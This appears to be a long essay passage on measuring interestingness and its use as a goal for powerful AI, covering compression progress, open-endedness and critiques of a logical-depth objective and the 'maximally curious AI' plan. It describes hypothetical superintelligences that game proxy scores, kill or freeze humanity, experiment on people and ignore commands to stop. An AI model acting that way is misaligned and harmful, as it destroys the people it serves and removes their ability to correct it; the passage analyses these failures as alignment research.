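Suppose an observer needs 900,000 bits to describe a million-bit record, then spots a pattern and needs only 700,000. The interest is the 200,000 bits saved. If the observer never finds another pattern, the interest falls to zero, although the description is still 700,000 bits long. A million-bit record of pure noise takes about a million bits to describe however long the observer studies it, so its interest is zero. A record whose pattern the observer already knows might take 50 bits both before and after study, so its interest is also zero.

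Schmidhuber illustrates the two kinds of boredom with someone who sits in the dark and someone who watches white noise on a screen. Similarly, a listener choosing a song won't want one they have just heard ten times, or one so strange that it sounds arbitrary. People who have studied Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more, on this account because they can hear patterns others miss.

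### A beginner reads the prime archive

A reader might open the archive of the first 10¹² primes without knowing what its 3 × 10¹³ bits mean, and gradually work it out.

| What the reader notices | Bits needed afterwards | Interest of this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 × 10¹³ | – |
| Only about one entry in 30 is a 1 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| After entry 2, no even entry is a 1 | 5.3 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹² |
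| After entry 3, no multiple of 3 is a 1 | 4.7 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| After entry 5, no multiple of 5 is a 1 | 4.3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| The 1s mark the primes | A few thousand | 4.3 × 10¹² |

After the last step, the archive is no longer interesting. Making it a billion times longer wouldn't change that, because the rule already predicts every new entry. A prime-finder has the rule from the start, so its own list can never be interesting to it in this sense.

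The table also shows a weakness in the formula. The reader's dullest observation, that most entries are 0, saves more than five times as many bits as the discovery that the string has to do with primes. The number of bits saved depends much more on how much data an insight shortens than on how deep the insight is.

A prime-finder's best work would score even lower. Most of its number theory speeds up calculations without shortening the description of the list of primes, so it scores zero under the basic formula. Schmidhuber also offers a version that counts running time, in which halving the time adds one bit. A theorem that made a test a million times faster would then score about 20 bits.

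### Does past progress predict future progress?

The formula measures interest only after the learning has happened, but someone choosing between futures needs a forecast. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define interest as the compression progress an observer can still expect. This fits a common usage, since people often call a thing interesting because they suspect there is more to find out about it.

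They imagine an observer who puts more and more computing effort into an object and keeps track of the shortest description available at each level of effort. A drop in length is a discovery. If the observer has reached level t and the last drop came at level m, the *stagnation length* is t − m. (The levels count bits of program length, and each one corresponds to a running time.)

The forecast depends on which of three assumptions we make about where objects come from. Under the length prior, a monkey types the object at random. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program that produces the object. The speed prior is like the algorithmic prior, but gives less weight to programs that run for a long time.

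For the length and algorithmic priors, they prove that the chance of another drop is roughly

2^−(t − m)

so each further level without a discovery halves it. The priors differ in how much a drop would be worth. Suppose the current description is 1,000 bits long and t is 200. A further drop would save about 2 bits on average under the length prior and about 400 under the algorithmic prior. It would also be about 800 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, which makes the expected saving some 160,000 times as large. Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is close to zero, because the observer would probably have found any quick description already.

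The proofs of these results allow an error in the exponent that grows with the logarithm of the object's length, so the results mean little for a short drought. The proofs also use the busy beaver function to convert effort into time, and most of the resulting times are too long for any physical computer.

To check more realistic cases, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems: about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in Rule 110 and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language. Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last discovery, the less progress remained on average. Forecasts under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

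If the same holds for number theory, a prime-finder that has discovered nothing for a very long time probably has little left to discover, even if it made great discoveries early on. In the proofs, the number and size of past discoveries hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. This supports Yudkowsky's picture of an inventive start followed by endless routine.

But mathematics may not resemble a typing monkey's output. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves suspect that some things, such as living systems and the Mandelbrot set, have new regularities at every scale. For these, a long record of discoveries might be a better sign than a recent one, but nobody knows whether number theory is one of them.

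### Output that stays novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a related property of whole systems. A system produces a series of items, and an observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error on item T after seeing the first t items. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if its output is both

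- novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)
- learnable: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Novelty means there is always something more surprising to come, and learnability means that studying the past always helps to predict it. A television showing noise stops being novel once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it is not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the new ones.

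The learnability condition is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, and the novelty condition adds that the supply of such progress must never run out. The prime archive fails for both of its readers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so a reader who predicts from the share of 1s finds later stretches easier to predict, and a reader who knows the rule makes no errors.

The prime-finder's mathematical journals might be more open-ended, but only for some readers. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them, but they are novel and learnable to a student of aerospace engineering. An average Go player can learn from AlphaZero for a while, until its style becomes too strange to imitate. By this standard, a civilisation far beyond human understanding is no more open-ended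 for humans than noise is.

The definition also only classifies systems as novel or not novel. An observer's error could rise from 1 towards 2 forever, in ever smaller steps, and the system would still count as novel. Two galaxies could both count as novel even if one offered far more to learn than the other.

### Trained models as judges

Measuring how well people predict a galaxy isn't practical, so some researchers use AI models trained on human writing and pictures as stand-ins for human judges. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OMNI*, using Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. They gave an agent 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 repetitive variants (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood), and 1,023 impossible tasks.

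| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress, with a language model marking some tasks as boring | 82 | 14 |

Learning progress, a recent change in the agent's success rate, is closely related to compression progress. It helped a great deal, but the variants still distracted the agent. A prime-finder that tests one number after another is rather like an agent that learns to collect five pieces of wood and then six. The experiment suggests that having something to learn isn't enough to make an activity interesting to people. However, the researchers decided in advance that repetition was boring, so the language model only had to match their judgment on easy cases. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model compare each new task with the most similar earlier ones, so the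 model in effect supplies the sameness rule.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, scored simulated worlds instead of tasks. They used a model that turns images into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to images that people would find similar. A world scored well if the list for each picture of it differed from the lists for all the earlier pictures. They tried all 262,144 rules of the same type as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It is encouraging that the Game of Life, which has fascinated people for over fifty years, came in the top 5%, but that group contains about 13,000 rules.

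Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that used each simulation's visual output to propose what the simulation should turn into next. When the simulation had to match only the latest proposal, its novelty score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 on average, from a typical level of about 0.05. When it had to match the whole list of proposals, the change was 0.002 ± 0.004, which could easily be chance. The second model was instructed to propose bold and creative ideas, but in one run it used the word "fragment" in four proposals in a row.

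The evidence closest to the prime-finder's work comes from mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, examined which results mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators put some on lists, and some have names. Gangloff fitted a separate model to each of these three markers, using features such as statement length and proof depth, and then tested how well a single set of weights could replace the three separate sets.

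For the main results, the separate weights ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one 78.3% of the time, and the shared weights did so 75.8% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the shared weights kept 25.8/28.3, or 91%, of the separate weights' margin over chance. They kept 99% for the lists and 98% for the named theorems. Individual authors' tastes differed in stable ways, but these differences were small compared with what everyone shared.

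Mathematicians therefore seem fairly uniform in what they find interesting, at least if singling out a theorem is a good sign that it is interesting. The shared weights favour theorems with deep, wide-ranging proofs that are long compared with the statement. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. A prime-finder, which values theorems only for what they lead to, might choose quite different ones. Gangloff also warns that agreement within one culture isn't objectivity, since its members may have learned to value the same things.

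### Whose interest should count?

One option is to judge futures by whether they interest people alive now. These people would find the prime-finder's list dull and might find some of its theorems thrilling. But a future that amazes readers in 2026 may bore their better-educated grandchildren. This standard would also count against any civilisation too advanced for people today to follow.

Another option is to ask the inhabitants whether their future is interesting. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who count fewer things as the same than humans do. A game level with slightly different colours is a new game to them, so they are never bored, though a human visitor would see them doing the same thing forever. He also imagines aliens who tire of things much faster than humans do. They might look at one day in one human life and not bother with the rest. Humans would find these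 aliens needlessly chaotic, because the aliens would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

If the inhabitants decide what counts as interesting, a civilisation of aliens who delight in each new shade could be as interesting as any other, and so could a prime-finder whose workers found every new prime enthralling. Yudkowsky instead judges by the human standard, and thinks two civilisations would find each other worth visiting only if they had similar kinds of boredom. Humans also vary somewhat in what they find interesting. A commenter contrasted people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked how to divide resources fairly when the second group's fun takes so much more energy.

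An ideal learner might seem to avoid these parochial choices. Hughes and colleagues suggest that if all reasonable observers made predictions close to those of Solomonoff induction, they would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data. An earlier draft of the 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Position*, likewise treats the mathematical measures as a limit that real learners strive towards.

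But a learner who has reached the limit already has the shortest description of everything it sees. It can't make progress, so by Schmidhuber's formula no galaxy is interesting to it. The judge would have to be an ideal beginner, who starts with the raw data and eventually learns all there is to learn. Its total interest in a record would be the record's raw length minus its Kolmogorov complexity. This measure ranks the four records of 3 × 10¹³ bits compared earlier in a strange order.

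| Record | Shortest description | Total interest to an ideal beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform gas | About 3 × 10¹³ bits | About 0 |
| Identical paperclips | At most about 10⁶ bits | About 3 × 10¹³ bits |
| First 10¹² primes | At most a few thousand bits | About 3 × 10¹³ bits |
| Varied civilisation | About 10¹³ bits | About 2 × 10¹³ bits |

The paperclips score higher than the varied civilisation because noticing that 30 million designs are identical saves an enormous number of bits. Counting separate discoveries instead would probably put the varied civilisation first, but someone would have to decide when two discoveries are the same, and the aliens would decide that differently.

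Something can be interesting to a kind of observer even if no such observer is present. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever adds water, and an unread book can be interesting in the sense that it would reward a reader. A galaxy with no minds could be interesting to humans in this sense. This leaves open whether being interesting would make the galaxy any better, which is the question Moore faced about unseen beauty.

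The observer in Schmidhuber's theory need not feel anything. A program can make compression progress, so an unconscious prime-finder doing research would count as interested in number theory. Schmidhuber would call an agent conscious whenever it actively uses an internal symbol for itself, but this leaves open whether the agent experiences anything. Anyone who thinks interest matters only if it is felt needs a further argument.

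### Interest as part of a good life

In 2020, the philosopher Lorraine Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi argued that interesting experiences are good for people in their own right, separately from pleasure and meaning. They describe a *psychologically rich* life as one full of varied and interesting experiences, including unpleasant ones and ones had second-hand through novels and films. A difficult year abroad, for example, might make a life better by being interesting, even if it added little happiness and served no great purpose.

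Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Between about 7% and 17% chose the rich life, depending on the country, and happiness was the most popular choice. This is modest evidence that people value an interesting life, since only a minority put it first, though people who would rank it second may still think it matters.

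Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses a different kind of interest. The book is about life in a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people could remove the feeling of boredom by adjusting their brains. Bostrom thinks a worry would remain, because a life might be *objectively* boring even if the person living it was fascinated. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), for example, a character called Peer, who lives as software, gives himself a passion for woodwork and contentedly makes more than 160,000 table legs.

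In one thought experiment, a person lives the same excellent day 10,000 times and forgets it every night, while another person lives 10,000 different days that are equally pleasant and feel equally interesting. If interest matters only as a quality of experience, as Besser and Oishi suggest, the two lives seem about equally good. Anyone who prefers the second life must care about something like Bostrom's objective interest, or about memory and personal growth.

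Bostrom also asks whether objective interest could run out. It probably could if it requires fundamental discoveries, since a civilisation can discover the basic laws of physics only once, and later findings tend to fill in details. A single life follows the same pattern, because a baby learns that objects persist and other people exist, and few adults learn anything so important again. Smaller novelties, such as new friends, jokes and local events, would take much longer to run out.

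How soon new things run out depends on the observer's memory. Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could store about 10⁵ bits for every second of a long life, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. At that rate, someone who lived for a billion years would take in ten million times more than they could keep. They would forget nearly everything, so they could keep meeting things that were new to them. A prime-finder with a galaxy's worth of storage forgets only what it chooses to, so it would run out of new things sooner.

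## What goes wrong when a future is chosen by its score?

Ranking a gas, a heap of paperclips, a prime archive and a varied civilisation sensibly is an easy test for a measure. The test covers only a few hand-picked futures, and a mistake affects only the resulting table. A powerful agent that has the same score as its goal will search every future it could bring about and build the one that scores highest. The ranking of familiar futures then hardly matters, because the agent will pass over all of them if something stranger scores higher.

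### Depth relative to human history

In 2014 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Proposal*, suggested logical depth as the basis for such a goal. The author had just heard Bostrom speak at Berkeley, and asked what anyone should program an all-powerful machine to maximise. The author didn't want to list human values. The aim was to find an abstract formula that would keep human history going, since a paperclip maximiser that killed everyone and wiped out their memories would leave things as if people had never existed. The post proposes maximising

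f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u describes the universe at some future time, and h describes human society when someone sets the goal. D(u) is the logical depth of that future. D(u/h) is its relative depth, the number of steps a computer given h and the shortest additional description it needs would take to compute u.

The author wanted the future to be interesting and still developing, which suggests that it should be deep. The author also wanted it to be *our* future. Depth alone wouldn't ensure this, because a machine could reach great depth by taking people apart and turning them into better computers. The author therefore divided by D(u) to penalise computation that didn't build on the human record. The author expected the winning future to take human history as its input and expand on it, preserving things that took evolution and culture a long time to produce, such as DNA, human psychology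 and political institutions. The penalty seemed so strict that the author worried it would lead to needless hostility to aliens.

### The readers' objections

A commenter called Manfred asked why the highest-scoring future should contain people, when the machine could overwrite their brains with a program for solving logic puzzles. The author replied that this would lower the score, because it would make the universe deeper and so increase D(u), the denominator.

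That reply doesn't account for the numerator, D(u/h). If the puzzles have nothing to do with people, h doesn't help compute the result, so D(u/h) is as large as D(u) and the ratio is 1. A future that continues human history gets less than 1, because h saves some of the computation. The formula therefore gives a higher score to futures unrelated to human history.

Manfred then imagined people kept alive as the parts of an enormous computer, each following simple instructions. The results might be very deep, but the people would probably be miserable. The author answered that the depth of such results would not be due to humanity, so there would be little gain in using people. The formula was meant to favour a world where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason to expect that it would. At the level of fundamental physics, a factory full of slaves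 and a happy school could be equally deep, and the factory looks simple only when described on a larger scale.

The author began to suspect a mistake in the mathematics and considered maximising K(u/h) instead, the length of the shortest description of the future given h. That would be worse, because random noise unrelated to human history would get the highest score.

In Manfred's next case, a spy named Alice scrambles a deep message with a one-time pad, a long random key that her own side also holds, much as Bennett hid a deep string behind random bits. To Bob, another spy who intercepts the message without the key, it is shallow noise. If the human record h serves as the key, a machine can produce results that are extremely deep relative to h but have almost no depth without it.

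The prime-finder's file of Mersenne exponents, for example, is about 6,600 bits long and, as far as anyone knows, takes about 4 × 10⁷⁷ steps to compute. Suppose the machine scrambles it with 6,600 random bits from the human record, such as old lottery draws. Without the record, the best description lists the bits, and printing them takes about 6,600 steps. With the record, a much shorter description exists, so the list no longer counts as incompressible, and the relative depth is about 4 × 10⁷⁷. A universe containing only this scrambled file would score about 6 × 10⁷³, although the author believed that every score would lie between 0 and 1.

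The author replied that adding random bits to a program doesn't change how long it runs, and that the human record is deep rather than random. But the key matters once the machine uses it for scrambling, and a full record of human society would contain plenty of randomness as well as depth. The author accepted that something was seriously wrong with the formula.

Another commenter suggested that people might produce the most depth when they are in pain, because pain makes them think frantically. If so, the machine would create huge numbers of people and torture them. The same commenter also compared a future in which they stub a toe a minute from now with one in which they don't. Nothing in the formula suggests that the second would score higher. This also means that nobody could safely try the formula on a weak machine and see it improve people's lives before giving it to a strong one.

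The author thought the two of them were discussing different problems, since the formula was meant to keep humanity in existence and stubbed toes don't threaten that. That is a fair answer about toes, but it doesn't address the torture, which also keeps humanity in existence. The commenter added that the toe problem requires ranking only two outcomes correctly, whereas protecting humanity requires correctly ranking every outcome that a powerful and inventive machine might think of.

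Another objection was that the machine could scan everyone's brain, store the scans in a secure vault, and then kill everyone. The author replied that starting again without using what humanity had already worked out would score badly. But the author also compared safe storage to freezing sick people until doctors find a cure, and said storage would still count as maintaining human existence. This concedes a great deal, because the formula contains a description of humanity, which can survive even if all the people it describes are dead.

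### Two revisions

During the discussion, the author first tried adding the depth of the human record to the top of the fraction:

(D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u)

Later the author dropped the fraction and proposed

D(u) − D(u/h)

noting that this was "like the opposite" of the original idea. It counts the steps that the human record saves, so a future that owes nothing to people scores zero. The author defended this version in a second post, *depth based supercontroller objectives take 2*.

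The table compares the three formulas using invented depths, with D(h) set at 100.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | Original | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 1 | 100 |
| Unrelated machines replace people | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Deep results scrambled with the human record | 1 | 400 | 400 | 500 | −399 |
| The record in a vault, everyone dead | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 99 |
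| Everyone frozen, machines busy with other work | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 1 | 100 |

The first two formulas rank the scrambled results first and the unrelated machines above continued human history. The second revision corrects both mistakes, but it gives frozen people the same score as living ones and rates the vault almost as highly.

These ties follow from the author's estimate that knowing h can save at most about D(h) steps. If the estimate is right, no future can score much above D(h), and a bare copy of the record scores nearly that much on the first day. Nothing people did afterwards could then raise the score noticeably.

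The frozen future comes from the discussion of the second post, where a reader imagined a machine that put people in stasis pods and then superheated the Moon. The author replied that heat increases entropy, not depth, and offered a better version of the objection, in which the machine freezes humanity and fills its surroundings with self-copying machines that form an intricate fractal. The author estimated that D(u/h) would then be roughly D(u) − D(h), as in the table.

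Others thought the machine would apply *key stretching* to the human record. Programmers use this deliberately slow calculation to turn a password into a code. The output would depend on the record without using anything interesting about it, and the machine could fill the universe with copies of the result. The author was unconvinced, because copying one result adds no depth. But the objection holds even without the copying, since a long calculation could start from the human record and still ignore everything people care about in it.

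One reader feared that the machine would keep people drugged in pods and feed them carefully chosen video and audio. The author replied that making choices is one of the most complicated things people do, so the formula should favour freedom. Neither had a calculation to support their claim.

The same reader argued that the formula depended almost entirely on h. Anyone who could describe humanity well enough to put it in the formula could just tell the machine not to let humanity disappear. The author answered that h didn't have to capture the essence of humanity. It could include everything that might matter, and human values would be somewhere in that record. But the record would also include slavery and smallpox, and the formula can't distinguish the parts worth continuing from the rest.

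The second post ends with a variant that replaces each depth with a weighted average over the different ways of computing the same thing. The author hoped this would give some weight to processes such as moral reflection, and thought the result would be "pretty good". Manfred had asked for a toy model with a complete proof, and the author had agreed it was needed, but the second post doesn't contain one. The objections about pods and h also apply to the variant.

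### Scoring well and scoring highest

In the first discussion, a reader who admired logical depth suspected that people's favourite futures would score fairly high on the original formula, but not highest. The author agreed and retreated to the claim that the machine would at least not threaten humanity's existence, partly because depth is so hard to compute that the machine would make little progress.

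Another commenter pointed out that many bad goals have the same features. For example, a machine could score futures by using flying cameras to count smiling people. A wonderful future would score well, but not highest. Suppose the cameras check eight billion faces once a second. The figures for value are invented.

| Future | Smiling per person | Smiles counted per day | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
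| Everyone is dead | None | 0 | 0 |
| Life much as it is now | 5 minutes a day | 2.4 trillion | 40 |
| A much happier world | 15 minutes a day | 7.2 trillion | 100 |
| Machines fix every face in a permanent smile | All day | 690 trillion | −100 |

The count ranks the first three futures correctly, and a historian could reasonably use it to compare two ordinary decades. But the machine would build the fourth future, which scores nearly a hundred times as high as the happier world.

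A score doesn't have to fail often for this to happen. Suppose it tracks value perfectly except in one future in a million, where it is far too high for reasons unrelated to value. Someone who compares four randomly chosen futures has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of including one of these overrated futures. An agent that searches a billion futures will find about a thousand of them and choose one. On average, that future will be no better than one picked at random.

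Making the measure more accurate helps, but making the agent more powerful reduces that benefit, because the agent finds flaws in the measure that the designers never considered. It is much safer to use a score to compare a short list of futures that people already have other reasons to want.

### Would a curious machine keep us because we are interesting?

Elon Musk thinks a well-chosen goal could protect people without mentioning them. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a machine trying to understand the universe would find humanity much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He makes the same case in early 2026 by comparing people with gas, dust and asteroids (The News International,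 *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*).

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in the interview *Elon Musk*. He said that Mars is boring because it is mostly rocks, so an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Patel asked whether people were really the most interesting collection of atoms, since the AI could turn those atoms into something else. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would provide only a few more nearly identical robots or solar cells, and would lose the information that people carry.

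Musk is right that people would take up few resources. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and a machine that had a whole galaxy would give up a far smaller share of its resources by leaving Earth alone. If it had even a slight interest in people and no better use for Earth, it might let them stay.

But the machine might have a better use for Earth. Patel suggested that it could make a million different kinds of robot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, and says Musk compares people only with trivial alternatives when he should be thinking about maximisation. This is again the difference between describing and choosing. Earth may well be more interesting than Mars, but the machine would compare Earth as it is with everything it could make out of Earth.

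Mowshowitz also objects that Musk treats understanding and interest as the same goal. A machine whose goal is to understand the universe has a reason to make it easier to understand, and humanity's future is easiest to understand if humanity goes nowhere. Curiosity may also be only a means. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* says that people mostly want truth because it helps them make predictions that serve their other goals. A machine curious for that reason would lose interest in people once it could predict them well enough.

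In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a reply to Musk's original announcement, Scott Alexander argues that even a machine that loved knowledge for its own sake might eventually lose interest in us. Scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then moved on to other experiments. Schmidhuber's account of interest implies the same outcome.

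Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations that use few resources. This is the vault from the 2014 discussion, reached through curiosity. Musk could answer that only real people show what humanity does next, but a machine whose goal was to learn how intelligent life behaves in general could learn more from a trillion varied simulations than from one history.

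If some people did survive, there might not be many. A researcher needs a random sample of about 9,600 people to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, what share of a population has some trait, even if the population is eight billion. A machine that learned mainly from samples could keep about one person in 830,000. Studying whole cities or economies would take more people, but not obviously billions, let alone a civilisation that spread to other stars.

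A machine's interest in people is an even weaker reason to expect it to treat them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. If the most unpredictable thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, the machine might grow a trillion fingers in vats. Mowshowitz also doubts that people would enjoy their lives if a machine arranged them to be as interesting to it as possible.

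Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many goals could produce that behaviour during training. A machine whose goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore Neptune's moons at first and later empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. A machine that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. One that judged interest by a formal measure of complexity might replace people with random noise, as maximising K(u/h) would. He adds that if people tell an obedient machine to be curious and it starts dissecting them, they can tell it to stop, but a machine whose only goal is curiosity wouldn't obey.

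Alexander still liked the spirit of the plan. He valued curiosity and shared Musk's unease about fixing one group's morality in a machine forever. He thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but not enough on its own to keep people safe.

Musk doesn't claim that the plan guarantees much. He told Patel that these were only probabilities, and that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and see what it becomes. But in the same interview, which TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* published in Chinese, he said that a machine a million times smarter than people probably wouldn't care about them. He said it might leave them to live in their habitat, as people leave chimpanzees. He also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times'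 *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*.

The chimpanzee comparison is a useful test because people find chimpanzees fascinating, yet wild chimpanzees are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. American laboratories also experimented on captive chimpanzees for decades. The experiments are harder for Musk to explain than the hunting and logging. He could reply that the hunters and loggers aren't the curious ones, and that a machine whose only goal is curiosity would not want timber, but many of the experimenters were trying to learn something. People who protect chimpanzees usually do it because they care what happens to the animals, not just because they find them interesting.

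Musk used the comparison again in an interview released on 1 December 2026. In the Chinese version, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says a superintelligence might watch and take notes on alliances and wars between nations, as people do with rival groups of chimpanzees. But he also praises a goal proposed at a safety conference years earlier, to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as people don't harm one another. A machine with that goal would have a reason to protect people even if it found them dull. Its designers would still have to measure freedom, and it would still look for the future with the highest score.

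## How should interest be weighed against welfare, size and variety?

A machine that maximises only interest, depth or freedom will sacrifice whatever its score leaves out. Counting several goods might help, but then someone has to decide how much interest would make up for a given loss of welfare. A ranking can't settle that, because it shows which futures are more interesting but not by how much.

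### From a ranking to a scale

Comparing gambles can turn a ranking of futures into a scale of how good they are. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) counts future A as more than twice as good as future B if a 50% chance of A, with extinction otherwise, would be better than B for certain. By the same method, if B for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of A, with extinction otherwise, then B is worth a tenth as much as A.

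We can give an empty galaxy, in place of extinction, a score of 0 and a small flourishing society a score of 1. If the prime-finder's galaxy is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the society and an empty galaxy otherwise, its score is p. This makes the 2009 dispute between Yudkowsky and Tyler more precise. When Yudkowsky says a future is worth "almost nothing", he implies that he would give it up for a very small chance of a good one. Tyler would have to require a much higher chance.

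The next table uses invented figures. The society has ten billion people, whose lives are each worth +10 a year. The prime-finder has 10¹⁷ workers at 10¹¹ research stations of the same design. If the workers may be conscious, each is worth an expected +0.5 or −0.3 a year, as in the earlier examples. One station has a complexity of 1, while the society has 100 because of its many languages and arts. The mixed view gives welfare 90% of the weight and complexity 10%.

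| View | Score of the prime-finder's galaxy (society = 1) |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, workers feel nothing | 0 |
| Total welfare, workers at +0.5 | 500,000 |
| Total welfare, workers at −0.3 | −300,000 |
| Complexity, counting the shared design once | 0.01 |
| Complexity, counting every station | 1 billion |
| Mixed, workers feel nothing, design counted once | 0.001 |
| Mixed, workers feel nothing, every station counted | 100 million |

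A score of 0.01 means that a 1% chance of the society is as good as a guarantee of the prime-finder's galaxy. A score of 500,000 means that someone should give up the society for any chance of the prime-finder's galaxy better than 1 in 500,000. Hardly anyone would accept that bet, even among people who think total welfare is what matters.

Some people's views can't be given a number in the table. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that can compare any two prospects and meet the standard conditions of expected utility theory. One of these conditions is continuity, which rules out treating some goods as infinitely more valuable than others. Someone might think the prime-finder's galaxy is better than an empty one, but still give it up for any chance of a flourishing society, however tiny. The scale would have to score both galaxies at 0, even though this person thinks one is better.

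### How value grows with resources

Most of the large numbers in the table come from size. The prime-finder has ten million times as many workers as the society has people, so on any view that adds up value, a slight value per worker outweighs everything that happens in the society. Even a 10% weight on complexity becomes large when multiplied across a hundred billion stations. Anyone who wants interest to count for only a little has to limit how far size can multiply it.

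On a *linear* view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. With *diminishing* returns, each extra star adds less than the one before. A *bounded* view also caps the total value of a future, whatever its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If each has 10¹¹ stars and a civilisation uses every star equally well, a civilisation that stops early scores very differently under these views.

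| How value grows | One star | One galaxy | 20 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |
| Square root | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Bounded, with one star reaching half the ceiling | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On the linear view, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would fall short by a factor of ten billion.

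Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all the others, as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. They mention a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is weak evidence about what a galaxy could support, but if the best use of a star is even ten times better than a typical good use, a cosmos full of typical good uses achieves only a tenth of its possible value.

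Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views, which put a ceiling on total value, are no more forgiving than linear ones. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, distant aliens have probably produced most of the value already, and humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that value rises almost linearly with it.

If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it puts goods and bads through separate curves, and one star's worth of either reaches half its limit. A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies of bliss and one star's worth of misery then scores about 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If the view instead subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the curve, small flaws matter much less. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery would then cancel out, and adding one more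 happy solar system would lift the total from worthless to mostly great.

They also offer a simpler model, in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores 0.03 and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Only about 1.5% score at least half that, 0.24. A civilisation of happy, free clones could fall far short on this model because it lacks diversity. An unconscious prime-finder would score zero for happiness, so its future would have zero value however much science it did.

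If we multiply the scores for different goods, we accept Yudkowsky's claim that losing one component can ruin everything. That claim fits some goods better than others. Discovery may be worth little to someone in agony, but a happy village with no science doesn't seem close to worthless.

The largest difficulty for this line of argument is the bet it recommends. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, on a restored Earth or beyond it. If that utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, then a 50% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia. On the linear view, even a 0.001% chance would be better. They admit this isn't intuitive but still accept that the utopia falls short. Someone could just as reasonably treat the bet as evidence against linear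 views.

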